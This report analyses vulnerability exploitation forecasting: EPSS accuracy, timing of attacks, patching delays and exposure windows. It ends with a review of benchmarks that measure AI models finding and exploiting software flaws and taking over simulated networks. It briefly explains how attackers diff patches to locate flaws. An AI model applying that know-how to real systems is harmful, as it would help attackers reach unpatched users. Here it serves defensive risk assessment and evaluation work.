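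Past exploitation is a strong sign of future exploitation, but EPSS uses the sensor logs only to train its model, not to calculate daily scores. FIRST gives two reasons. When the developers tried recent exploitation as an input, the model relied on it so heavily that it gave low scores to all flaws without a recorded attack, including those whose attacks the sensors had missed. The other reason is that the companies that share their logs also sell them, and a score that jumped after every attack would give that information away.

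This separation is incomplete, however, because version 3 of EPSS used a listing in CISA's catalogue as an input. A score could therefore rise because CISA had already confirmed an attack, so a fair test of EPSS has to use scores from before the exploitation became known. FIRST advises that direct evidence of exploitation should override the score.

### Coverage, efficiency and the severity score

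Two measures describe how well a method picks out the flaws that attackers will use:

coverage = exploited flaws in the selection ÷ all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws in the selection ÷ all flaws in the selection.

Suppose a company fixes 200 flaws, and attackers later exploit 20 of those and 30 others. The company's coverage is 20 out of 50, or 40%, and its efficiency is 20 out of 200, or 10%. Fixing more flaws usually raises coverage and lowers efficiency.

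Jacobs and colleagues compared several selection rules against the attacks of December 2022. The two efficiencies marked "about" follow from their other figures.

| Rule for selecting flaws | Share of all CVEs selected | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% | about 6% |
| EPSS version 3 score of 8.8% or more | 7.3% | 82% | about 46% |
| EPSS version 3 score of 36% or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
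| Exploit available in Metasploit | about 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |
| Listed in CISA's catalogue | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

CVSS is a weak predictor of exploitation. Fixing every CVE scored 7 or higher would have meant fixing 58% of all CVEs. That would have covered 82% of the exploited flaws, compared with 58% for a random selection of the same size. EPSS reached the same 82% coverage with an eighth as many fixes. Severity is still relevant, since EPSS uses the components of the CVSS score among its inputs.

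The result for CISA's catalogue supports the developers' refusal to raise the score to 100% for every flaw known to have been exploited. Attackers had used all of the catalogue's flaws at some point, but the sensors recorded attempts against only 53% of them that month.

### Five versions and a score of 0.633

The developers also compare versions using a single score. They sort all CVEs from highest to lowest probability, work down the list, and note the efficiency at each level of coverage. The score is the average of those efficiencies, which statisticians call the area under the precision-recall curve, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

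| Version | Released | Main changes | Score in December 2022 | Score in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | 16 inputs and a simple formula for the chance of exploitation in the first year after publication | 0.300 | |
| 2 | February 2022 | 1,164 inputs, decision trees, and a forecast for the next 30 days | 0.429 | |
| 3 | March 2023 | 1,477 inputs and more sensor data | 0.779 | |
| 4 | March 2025 | Malware records, alerts from individual machines, and mentions on hundreds of websites | | 0.514 |
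| 5 | June 2026 | Better recognition of exploit code and a new calibration | | 0.633 |

The developers switched from a one-year forecast to a 30-day one because users said the longer forecast did not help them plan the next round of updates. The change also put version 1 at a disadvantage in the 2022 comparison, which tested it on 30-day forecasts even though it was built for one-year forecasts.

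Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports the two scores for May 2026, and a score of about 0.025 for random guessing. It appears to use the same measure as the earlier test. A random ordering's efficiency is roughly the same at every point and equals the share of all flaws that attackers exploit. The 0.025 therefore implies that about 2.5% of the 318,000 scored CVEs, or some 8,000, had recorded attacks during the month tested, including failed attempts. That is fewer than the 12,000 a month the company reported with version 4, perhaps because the test used a different month or a narrower set of sensors.

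Version 5's score is its average efficiency over all levels of coverage. At 63%, it is about 25 times that of guessing and 23% higher than version 4's. This does not mean that version 5 is right about 63% of flaws. Version 3 scored higher, at 0.779, but its test used different months, sensors and CVEs, so the drop does not show that EPSS has become worse.

Some of version 5's advantage may come from newer training data, since version 4 was 14 months old when it scored 0.514. Empirical Security said in 2025 that version 3 had lost a little accuracy over its two years of use.

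### Forecasts for a group of flaws

For a group of flaws, the sum of the probabilities gives the expected number that attackers will exploit. Take an invented batch of 2,000 newly published AI-found CVEs. EPSS gives 1,900 of them a score of 0.2%, 90 a score of 3%, and 10 a score of 30%. The expected number exploited in the next 30 days is

1,900 × 0.002 + 90 × 0.03 + 10 × 0.3 = 3.8 + 2.7 + 3 = 9.5.

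The largest share comes from flaws that a sensible defender would not prioritize. Counting only the ten high-scoring flaws would give an expected total of three instead of 9.5. The 9.5 figure covers flaws with exploitation attempts in the sensor logs, so the expected number of new entries in CISA's catalogue would be far smaller.

To calculate the chance that attackers exploit at least one flaw, FIRST's *What is EPSS?* uses the example of an organisation with 100 flaws, each with a 5% chance of exploitation. The chance that attackers exploit none of them is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the chance that they exploit at least one is 99.4%. This includes exploitation anywhere the sensors cover, so the organisation's own chance of being attacked could be much lower.

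FIRST's calculation assumes that the flaws are independent, so learning that one was exploited does not change the odds for the others. Flaws in the same product are often not independent, because an attacker who studies the product may find uses for several of them. Suppose that attackers take an interest in a product in one month out of ten, and that each of its 100 flaws has a 41% chance of exploitation in that month and a 1% chance in each of the other months. The average is still 5% per flaw, but the chance that at least one is exploited in a given month is about 67%, compared with 99.4% if the flaws are independent.

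The expected number is five in both cases because dependence between flaws does not change the sum of their probabilities, but it does change how much the count varies. If the flaws are independent, the count would usually be between one and nine, whereas for the product that attackers study in bursts, it would be about one in most months and about 41 in a bad one. Forecasts of AI-found flaws are prone to this problem because a single AI search often finds dozens of flaws in one product. One flaw on 100 laptops is an extreme case of dependence, and it should enter the calculation only once because it has one EPSS score.

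### Estimating whether exploitation has already happened

The US standards agency NIST has proposed a way to combine a flaw's past scores. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, estimate the probability that somebody has already observed exploitation of the flaw. They divide the time since its first EPSS score into 30-day periods and take the score on the first day of each:

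LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Here p₁ is the score at the start of the first period, p₂ the score at the start of the second, and so on. If the last period is incomplete, its score shrinks in proportion to the days elapsed. Suppose the Lantern flaw scored 2%, 10% and 5% at the start of its first three periods. The chance of no observed exploitation in 90 days is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 83.8%, so the LEV is 16.2%. If only 15 days of the third period had passed, the 5% would become 2.5% and the LEV would be 14%.

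Small scores can add up to a high LEV over time. In Mell and Spring's example, a flaw in the WordPress plugin SupportCandy never scored above 16% at the start of a period, but its LEV was 70% after 20 periods.

Mell and Spring treat the result as a lower bound because EPSS assumes no earlier exploitation and attackers tend to keep using a flaw once it has worked for them. But according to FIRST, EPSS has no information on whether anyone has already exploited the flaw, so a score is an average over flaws that attackers already use and flaws that they ignore. If attackers use the same five of 100 similar flaws every month and never touch the rest, the correct score for each flaw is 5% every month. After three months, the formula gives each flaw a 14% chance of past exploitation, although attackers have used only five of the 100. LEV can therefore be too high as well as too low.

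Mell and Spring's totals give some reason for caution. By adding up the LEVs of all 273,979 CVEs in January 2025, they estimated that 14.6% had been exploited, more than double the 6.4% in the sensor data that Jacobs and colleagues used. They note that older flaws have had more time to be exploited, but warn that the older data contain more errors, partly because early versions of EPSS were less accurate. For the 66,125 CVEs that had only ever had EPSS version 3 scores, the estimate was 1.5%. They say the metric's margin of error is unknown because testing it would require exploitation data that companies do not publish.

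LEV cannot replace a catalogue of known cases, because even a list of every flaw with an LEV of 10% or more contained at most 60% of CISA's entries. Mell and Spring suggest combining LEV with a catalogue. Flaws in the catalogue would get a probability of 100%, and each other flaw would get the higher of its EPSS score and its LEV.

Anyone who extends a 30-day score to a year faces the same difficulty. Hellsten and colleagues do this by assuming that the score stays constant and that each month is independent, an approach they call naive. A score of 5% then becomes 46% over a year. If attackers used the same flaws every month, the right answer would still be 5%. For a group of flaws, it is safer to start from a cohort rate observed over a full year and use EPSS only to decide which flaws should get a higher or lower estimate than the average.

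### A test on newly published flaws

The developers' tests cover CVEs of every age, including old ones that automated attacks try month after month. It is fairly easy to forecast that such attacks will continue. Martinuz and Ceravolo set a harder task, using CVEs published from 17 March to 31 December 2025 and from January to March 2026. They reconstructed each flaw's CVSS and EPSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication and removed the flaws that CISA had already listed as exploited. They then selected the top 5% by each score and counted how many of them CISA added to its catalogue in the following 180 days. They repeated the count for the top 1% and the top 10%.

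| CVEs published | Share selected | Later CISA entries | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS | Possible range for CVSS, depending on ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 1% | 40 | 8 | 5 | 3 to 9 |
| March to December 2025 | 5% | 40 | 16 | 5 | 3 to 9 |
| March to December 2025 | 10% | 40 | 20 | 9 | 3 to 9 |
| January to March 2026 | 1% | 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| January to March 2026 | 5% | 11 | 3 | 4 | 1 to 5 |
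| January to March 2026 | 10% | 11 | 3 | 5 | 1 to 5 |

The ties arise because CVSS scores have only one decimal place. At the 5% budget, each list held 758 of the early 2026 flaws. CVSS scored 169 flaws above 9.8 and 1,434 at exactly 9.8, so most of its list depended on how the researchers broke the tie. They chose the flaws published first, which included three of the four tied flaws that CISA later listed. As a result, the CVSS list contained four CISA-listed flaws and the EPSS list contained three. If the researchers had chosen randomly among the tied flaws, the CVSS list would have contained 2.6 on average, slightly fewer than the EPSS list.

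For 2025, no choice among the tied flaws could bring CVSS's total above nine, so EPSS clearly did better on that set of flaws, though it might not on another. Of the later entries, 17 appeared on only one of the two lists, 14 of them on the EPSS list. If the methods were equally good and the flaws independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 80 trials. Martinuz and Ceravolo did not run this test, because the flaws may well be related, but their result is still good evidence for EPSS. In early 2026, two flaws appeared only on the CVSS list and one only on the EPSS list, too few to favour either method.

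The figures also do not show that EPSS became worse in 2026. Coverage in 2025 was 16 out of 40, or 40%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%. Coverage in 2026 was 3 out of 11, or 27%, with a range of roughly 10% to 57%, which includes the entire 2025 range.

For a forecaster, EPSS's advantage over CVSS matters less than how much both missed. At the 5% budget, 21 of the 40 later entries from 2025 and six of the 11 from 2026 were on neither list. The selection also came too late for many flaws, since CISA had already listed 92 of the 2025 flaws by their 30th day, more than twice as many as it listed in the following 180 days. Repeating the exercise seven days after publication included some of these early cases, and EPSS then caught 23 of 60, while CVSS caught 14.

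Within the 180 days, 0.83% of the flaws on the EPSS list entered CISA's catalogue (the list's efficiency), compared with 0.10% of all the 2025 flaws in the test. A flaw on the list was therefore about eight times as likely as average to enter the catalogue. A forecaster can use EPSS to divide new flaws into groups with very different odds, but not to identify most of the flaws that will be exploited.

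The results also depended on who assigned the severity scores. Most scores came from software makers and other outside providers rather than the US government's National Vulnerability Database. When Martinuz and Ceravolo disregarded the outside scores, the number caught by CVSS fell from five to one for 2025 and from four to zero for 2026. Anyone reporting how well CVSS predicts exploitation therefore needs to specify whose scores they used.

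### Fake exploits and attackers with new tools

Published exploit code is one of the strongest signals in EPSS, and AI has made it easy to publish code that only looks like an exploit. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how VulnCheck researchers review exploits posted on GitHub. They used to accept about 51%, but the share fell to about 45% in 2026. The most common reason for rejection is that the project contains no exploit code, and many of these projects are AI-written summaries. The second most common is that the exploit is a fake written by AI. Peterson warns that many commercial products treat any project posted as an exploit as a sign of risk without checking it.

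If EPSS did the same, a fake exploit for the Lantern flaw could raise its score even though attackers were no closer to using it. Fake exploits could also make the training data less accurate. GreyNoise's *The PoC Pollution Problem* (2025) warns that security teams may write ineffective detection rules from fake code. GreyNoise supplied some of the sensor records for version 3. A rule based on a fake exploit may miss a real attack, and the flaw would then count as unexploited when the developers next train the model.

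The developers responded in version 5 with a better classifier for exploit code. They also adapted a measure of how many people bookmark or copy an exploit on GitHub, from *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026). This should help, since Peterson found that fake exploits attract few bookmarks. But popularity takes time to build, so the measure adds little on the first day, and anyone could try to inflate it. Jacobs and colleagues raised the possibility of such manipulation in 2023 but knew of no case of it.

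Changes in what attackers can do are harder to correct for. EPSS relies on attackers continuing to favor flaws with the features that attracted them in the past. If AI lets unskilled criminals exploit flaws that used to require weeks of expert work, the model will keep giving those flaws low scores until the sensors have detected enough attacks and the developers have retrained it. Jacobs and colleagues also considered whether attackers might switch to low-scoring flaws because defenders leave them for later, but had no evidence of this.

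This dispute became public in 2026, when Anthropic advised defenders to fix the flaws in CISA's catalogue first and then everything above a chosen EPSS score. According to daily.dev's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge*, some security leaders considered EPSS essential for handling the volume, while others objected that it relies on lagging data. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* defends EPSS as the best global baseline available.

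The developers respond to the criticism that their data lag by saying that the inputs change every day and that regular retraining picks up new trends. But retraining has been less regular than planned. When version 3 was current, FIRST promised on its questions page to update the model at least twice a year. All the scores that Martinuz and Ceravolo used, from March 2025 to the end of April 2026, came from a single model dated March 2025. AI discovery grew quickly during those 13 months, but the patterns of attacker behaviour built into the model did not change.

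Outsiders cannot check the calibration directly, because the companies that supply the sensor records do not allow FIRST to share them. But a forecaster can look for drift with public data, by adding up the EPSS scores of each month's new CVEs 30 days after publication and comparing the total with the number that CISA lists over the next six months. The two numbers count different events, so they will never be equal, but their ratio should stay fairly steady. If CISA's additions began to grow faster than the EPSS totals, it would suggest that attackers were using flaws that the model scores low, and forecasters would need to raise any estimates based on EPSS.

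## Estimating how soon exploitation comes

EPSS does not predict the day exploitation starts. An early start matters because fewer owners have installed the fix by then. Published figures for the usual delay range from a week before the fix to 80 days after publication, mainly because they measure the time between different events.

### Four delays that reports confuse

Suppose Lantern's maker releases a fix on 1 March and publishes the CVE record on 4 March. Criminals begin attacking on 10 March. VulnCheck lists the flaw on 2 April, after one of its feeds reports the attack traffic. A typical owner installs the fix on 13 April.

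| Delay | Lantern example | Use in a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| From fix to first attack | 9 days | When harm can begin |
| From fix to installation | 43 days | When a system becomes safe |
| From publication to first attack | 6 days | A substitute when the date of the fix is unknown |
| From publication to catalogue entry | 29 days | Predicting what a catalogue will contain |

A harm forecast needs the time from a fix's release to the first attack and the time from its release to its installation. Criminals can break into the typical Lantern server from 10 March to 13 April, so its exposure window after the fix is 34 days. The date of the catalogue entry changes this window only if the owner waits for the entry before updating.

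Forecasters often have to use the publication date in place of the date of the fix. The two dates are close for most flaws. An older analysis on the Google Threat Intelligence Group blog found that 59% of flaws got a patch on the day of disclosure. The average gap was about nine days because a few took much longer to patch. Microsoft, for example, took five months to patch one Windows flaw that became public in December 2018.

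The date of the first attack is less certain. According to the same analysis, it often stays undisclosed, and attacks may have gone unnoticed before the first recorded one. Real delays are therefore probably shorter than the recorded ones.

### What the headline figures average over

Three estimates of how soon exploitation comes differ, but they can all be right. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates a mean time to exploit of minus seven days for 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Garrity gives a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Rapid7, another security company, found that 71% of the exploitation it tracked in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

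| Source | Timed from | Timed to | Flaws included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Release of the fix | First known attack | Exploited flaws that Google tracks, including zero-days |
| VulnCheck | Publication of the CVE | Evidence that puts the flaw on its list | 495 newly exploited flaws of any age |
| Rapid7 | Public disclosure | Exploitation | 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity |

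Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports a mean of 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and five days for 2023.

Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, takes the latest figure to mean that attackers often exploit flaws a week before a patch exists, but the figure is a mean, which cannot show how often something happens. If attackers start exploiting nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it, the mean is (9 × 10 − 160) ÷ 10 = −7 days, even though the patch came first in nine of the ten cases.

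*Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) reports that 97 of the 138 flaws in Google's 2023 sample were zero-days, meaning that attackers exploited them before a fix was available. But the sample leaves out most routine attacks, and it doesn't cover the 99% or so of flaws that nobody is known to exploit.

VulnCheck's median is much longer partly because its list includes old flaws. One published in 2019 and first seen exploited in 2026 counts as a delay of about seven years. Garrity also found that the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93% to 23.43%. The median still got shorter because more flaws were exploited in the weeks after publication.

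Rapid7 tracks a small group of flaws that suit fast attacks. Of the 43 flaws, 34 required no password and no action by a victim, so attackers could start scanning the internet as soon as they had a working exploit. Pogorelec also gives an average delay of three days. A mean of three days is barely possible if 29% of cases took longer than a week, so the average is probably a median or counts zero-days as negative delays. The 71% exploited within a week amounts to about 30 flaws, in a quarter when more than 21,000 CVEs came out in July and August alone. That percentage is a reasonable guide to how soon attacks come for the severe flaws that attackers do exploit, but it can't be used to predict how many such flaws there will be.

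### How a surge of new flaws shortens the median

A median like VulnCheck's can fall even if attackers take as long as before to exploit each flaw. Suppose software makers publish 500 flaws a day, and attackers eventually exploit five from each day's batch, one after 5 days and the others after 80, 120, 300 and 900 days. Then publication doubles to 1,000 flaws a day, and attackers exploit two from each new batch at each of those ages.

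A hundred days after the change, the flaws that attackers use at 5 and 80 days old come from the larger batches, while those they use at 120 days or more still come from the smaller batches from before the change.

| Newly exploited flaws on one day, by age | 5 days | 80 days | 120 days | 300 days | 900 days | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication doubles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 120 days |
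| 100 days after | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80 days |
| More than 900 days after | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 120 days |

The median falls by a third and then recovers, although no flaw is attacked sooner. A forecaster who mistook the fall for attackers getting faster would expect it to continue.

The surge in CVEs probably explains only part of VulnCheck's figures. In the example, the number of very early attacks doubles when the number of published CVEs doubles, but in Garrity's data the number within 31 days of publication stayed at about 200 per half-year.

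The median is also sensitive to small changes, because few flaws have delays near it. In 2025, 334 of the 882 dated flaws on VulnCheck's list had evidence of exploitation by day 31, and 441, or half, had it by day 120, so only 107 flaws fell in the three months between. At that density, about 5% of a list, or some 27 flaws for early 2026, is enough to move the median by 40 days. A single new feed that detects attacks quickly could produce the whole change.

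A cohort exploitation rate with a short follow-up, such as 31 days, is a better guide to attackers' speed because old flaws cannot affect it, although adding new sensors can still change it.

### More attacks after the fix

The total held steady at 200, but the timing of exploitation shifted. In 2025, VulnCheck recorded 254 flaws exploited by the day of publication and 80 more within the following 31 days. In the first half of 2026, 23.43% of 495 flaws, or 116, were exploited by publication day. Subtracting these from the 200 early cases leaves roughly 80 exploited in the month after publication, as many in six months as in all of 2025. The subtraction is rough because Garrity groups the 200 by publication date and the 116 by listing date.

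Google's data suggest the same. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that exploited zero-days rose from eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in January to August 2026. Exploited n-days, the other flaws in the data, rose from about 2.5 a month to seven and account for 60% of the total increase.

Mascellino reports that Google counted 22 zero-days in August. That brings the total for the first eight months of 2026 to about 88. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 in all of 2025 and a record 100 in 2023. Without August, the 2026 average would be about nine a month, close to the 2025 level. The high August count may be chance, but 2026 was already likely to break the record. Investigators sometimes discover a zero-day attack long after it happened, so the 2026 total could rise further.

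The shift towards n-days affects how to read Mandiant's next figure. Zero-days made up about 76% of Google's exploited flaws in 2025 and 61% in 2026. If attackers used zero-days 20 days before the fix on average, and n-days 40 days after it, the mean would rise from about minus six days to plus three solely because n-days became a larger share. Journalists might report that attackers had slowed down, even though they exploited far more flaws that year.

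Attackers can exploit n-days quickly because a fix shows them where to look. Before the Lantern update, someone looking for a flaw has to search the whole program. Afterwards, they can compare the old and new versions and see that only a few lines have changed, all in the photo upload. The new lines check a file's contents as well as its name, which suggests that the old version would accept any file with the right kind of name. The attacker installs the old version on a spare machine and tries different files until one gets through.

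The announcement often helps too, by naming the faulty component and describing what an intruder could do with it. If the maker supplies only machine code, the comparison takes more skill, but the changes still narrow the search. Greig reports that Google's analysts think attackers may find it easier to automate this work with AI than to discover new zero-days.

Their example is CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more were doing so by the seventh day. An organisation that installed updates once a month would probably have fixed the flaw only after all six groups had begun exploiting it.

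### How long owners take to install fixes

Verizon's 2026 breach report covers more than 13,000 organisations and suggests that patching has slowed. The median time to fully fix a flaw from CISA's catalogue was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of such flaws, down from 38%. The median organisation also had 16 of these flaws to patch, up from 11, as IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports.

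The 43-day median probably makes patching look faster than it is. If organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws, a median over all of them could not be calculated yet, because fewer than half had been completely fixed. The figure must describe either completed repairs or something narrower, such as single detections. Blizine (2026) reports that organisations had partly fixed another 58% of the flaws and done nothing about 16%. Some of that 16% were presumably recent, and organisations may have patched them later.

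CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive issued on 10 June, orders US federal civilian agencies to fix vulnerabilities faster. It sets the deadline for each flaw by four factors: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. CISA publishes the last three for every CVE, so an agency has to work out only which of its systems are exposed. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) reports that the agency then has three days, 14 days, 60 days or until the next system upgrade, depending on the combination. The deadline is three days for a flaw in the catalogue that affects an exposed system if attackers can automate the exploitation or gain total control. These are calendar days, and an agency that cannot install a fix in time must switch the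 system off or take it off the internet.

Few flaws should need to be fixed within three days. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA examined, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Beardsley still expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

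It is too early to settle that disagreement. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to comply with the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, has made matching rules mandatory from the same date. CISA had already set a short deadline in at least one urgent case. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that CISA had given federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

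A forecast of worldwide harm should give the directive little weight for now. It does not bind private companies, although CISA encourages them to follow it. These three-day deadlines also depend on a catalogue entry, so somebody has usually seen an attack before the deadline starts, and even agencies that complied perfectly would be exposed to the earliest attackers.

### Calculating an exposure window

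For a flaw that attackers will eventually exploit, the patching curve gives the share of affected servers still without the fix on each day, and the attack curve gives the chance that attacks have begun by that day. Multiplying the two combines the owners' speed with the attackers' and gives the expected share of servers that attackers could exploit that day.

If the median installation time is 43 days, 50 of the 100 servers lack the fix on day 43. If the chance that attacks have begun by then is 31%, the expected number of servers open to an active attack that day is 50 × 0.31, or about 16. Adding up the daily numbers and dividing by 100 gives the average number of days each server is exposed.

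A simple pair of curves makes the sum easy. Let half of the remaining servers get the fix in every further M days, and let the chance that attacks have not begun halve every K days. On day t, the share of servers without the fix is 2^(−t/M), and the chance that attacks have begun is 1 − 2^(−t/K). The sum of their products over all days is close to

average exposed days = 1.44 × M² ÷ (M + K).

With M at 43 days, two values of K cover a wide range. A median of four days puts about 70% of first attacks within a week, as in Rapid7's data. The slow case is a median of 80 days, a figure taken from VulnCheck, although VulnCheck measures a different interval.

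| Median time from fix to first attack | Exposed days per server | If attackers take half as long | If owners take half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 57 | 59 | 26 |
| 80 days | 22 | 32 | 7 |

When attackers already start within days, halving their delay adds only two days of exposure, because nearly all the servers are still unpatched when the attacks begin. Even if attacks began at the moment of the fix, average exposure would be only 62 days. When attackers typically wait months, halving the delay increases exposure by almost half. AI that speeds up attacks could therefore do more damage through flaws that attackers used to exploit slowly than through those they already exploited within a week.

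Faster installation reduces exposure in both cases, by 54% and 70%. It helps less with zero-days because it cannot shorten the exposure before a fix exists. If attacks begin 30 days before the fix, each server is exposed for those 30 days and an average of 62 days afterward, or 92 in total. Halving the installation time reduces the total to 61 days.

The calculation assumes that owners don't patch faster when they hear of attacks, though some would. Its larger weakness is the patching curve, which assumes that almost every server is patched after a year. Real systems can stay unpatched for much longer. By the end of June 2026, 46% of the exploited flaws that Cisco Talos was tracking for the year dated from 2025 or earlier, even though companies are supposed to patch within 30 to 90 days.

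In a pessimistic case, 16% of servers get no fix for a whole year, matching the share of flaws that organisations in Verizon's data left unfixed, and the rest follow the curve. If attacks start after a median of four days, the average exposure over the year rises from 57 days to about 105, and the neglected servers account for more than half of it. If the other owners halve their installation time, the average falls to about 80 days. If half of the neglected servers follow the curve instead, and the other owners patch no faster, it falls to about 81.

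## Reading an AI benchmark for finding and exploiting flaws

Much of the public evidence on how much AI could help attackers comes from benchmarks, because attackers rarely reveal how much it helps them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to different AI systems and score by the same rule. The scores are easy to misread because tasks and testing conditions vary widely. For example, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one test of exploit writing and 39% on a version of that test with newer flaws.

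### Four kinds of task

A tester could set an AI system four tasks using Lantern, the invented web server. The first is to search Lantern's code for flaws that nobody has pointed out. The second is to read a description of the photo-upload flaw and produce a file that triggers it. The third is to turn that file into an exploit that runs a program of the AI's choice on the server. The fourth is to start inside the network of a company that uses Lantern and try to take over the whole network.

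*SEC-bench Pro* (2026) tests how well an AI can find flaws. Its 344 items come from two browser engines, which run the code in web pages, and from the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The AI must provide a proof of concept, so a vague warning gets no credit. The test runs also uncovered three flaws outside the set, and Google paid a $20,000 bounty.

Searching current software for unknown flaws is closer to an attacker's work than searching for known ones. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has models do this in a test called FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a stronger result. In tests led by experts, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them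 to run commands on the underlying computer. The results may differ because the two organisations define "hardened" differently, or because OpenAI's experts steered the model towards promising parts of the code.

CyberGym is the best-known test of reproducing a flaw from a description. It has 1,507 items, all from widely used open-source programs. The testers use builds that stop at the first memory error, so they can tell whether the AI's input triggered the flaw. By August 2026, Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash had scored 96%, according to Forkast, which leaves little room for the test to separate the best models.

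A crash shows that a program has lost control of its memory, but an attacker still has to take control of that memory. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI can do this with 898 real flaws. The AI gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to write an exploit. Each target holds a secret value that only code with forbidden privileges can read. The AI succeeds if it submits that value and a second AI confirms from the log of the attempt that it used the intended flaw.

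The scores of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, show how much harder it is to exploit flaws than to reproduce them. It scored 81.8% on CyberGym, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. ExploitGym includes 520 flaws in the same sort of program, many of them taken from CyberGym. GPT-5.5 exploited 71 of these (14%) with standard defences off and 10 (2%) with them on. Some of the 520 may be impossible to exploit, since Wang and colleagues do not have an exploit for each one.

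The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can take over a network by building simulated company networks called cyber ranges. The Last Ones, one of its earlier ranges, has about 20 machines and a planned 32-step attack route, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy, and published the first results in December. The newest model took it over in all 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

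The 2026 scores in the table come from Machine Heart, Forkast, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* and Constantin.

| Task | Test | Items | What counts as success | A leading score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | SEC-bench Pro | 344 flaws | A valid proof of concept | 69.8% (GPT-5.5-Cyber) |
| Reproduce a described flaw | CyberGym | 1,507 flaws | An input that triggers the flaw | 96% (MAI-Cyber-1-Flash) |
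| Write an exploit | ExploitGym | 898 flaws | Forbidden code runs, through the intended flaw | 42.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Take over a network | Zero Energy | 1 network | The network is compromised without human help | 12 of 12 runs (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Other tests of exploit writing are much smaller. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) has 45 tasks on the Linux and Windows kernels. CVE-Bench, which covers critical flaws in web applications, and BountyBench have 40 items each, so one item moves the score by 2.5 percentage points.

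Scores on small sets also depend heavily on which flaws the testers choose. In 2024, GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their descriptions, while the best early result on CVE-Bench was 13%. Both scores are now outdated.

### Conditions that change a score

The first thing to check is where the flaws came from. If the testers use known flaws, they can grade the answers, but then every item contains a flaw to find, whereas an attacker searching a real program may spend a week on code with no useful flaw. Planted flaws, such as those the US defence research agency DARPA put into real programs for its AI Cyber Challenge, have the same drawback and may also be easier to spot than natural mistakes.

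The target an AI attacks matters as much as the flaw. *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a system that reads a CVE record, builds a small web application around the vulnerable software and then attacks it. The system triggered 409 of 603 flaws (67.8%) for $1.50 per CVE. But it designs each application to make success possible and visible, for example by showing error messages that a careful programmer would hide. The 67.8% also depends largely on whether the system could build a working application. It failed to do so for 179 of the flaws, and it triggered 96.5% of the rest. Triggering a flaw is only the lowest of FORGE's three levels of success, and the highest is giving the attacker full control.

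ExploitGym tests defences built into software, not the people and programs that watch a network. In the main test, Wang and colleagues switched off protections such as the random placement of data in memory, which makes it harder for an attacker to predict where anything is. Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws (17%). When the researchers repeated those 157 tasks with the protections on, it succeeded in 45 (5% of the full set). *ExploitBench* (2026) leaves every protection on, so it resembles a real browser more closely, but it covers only 41 flaws in a single browser engine.

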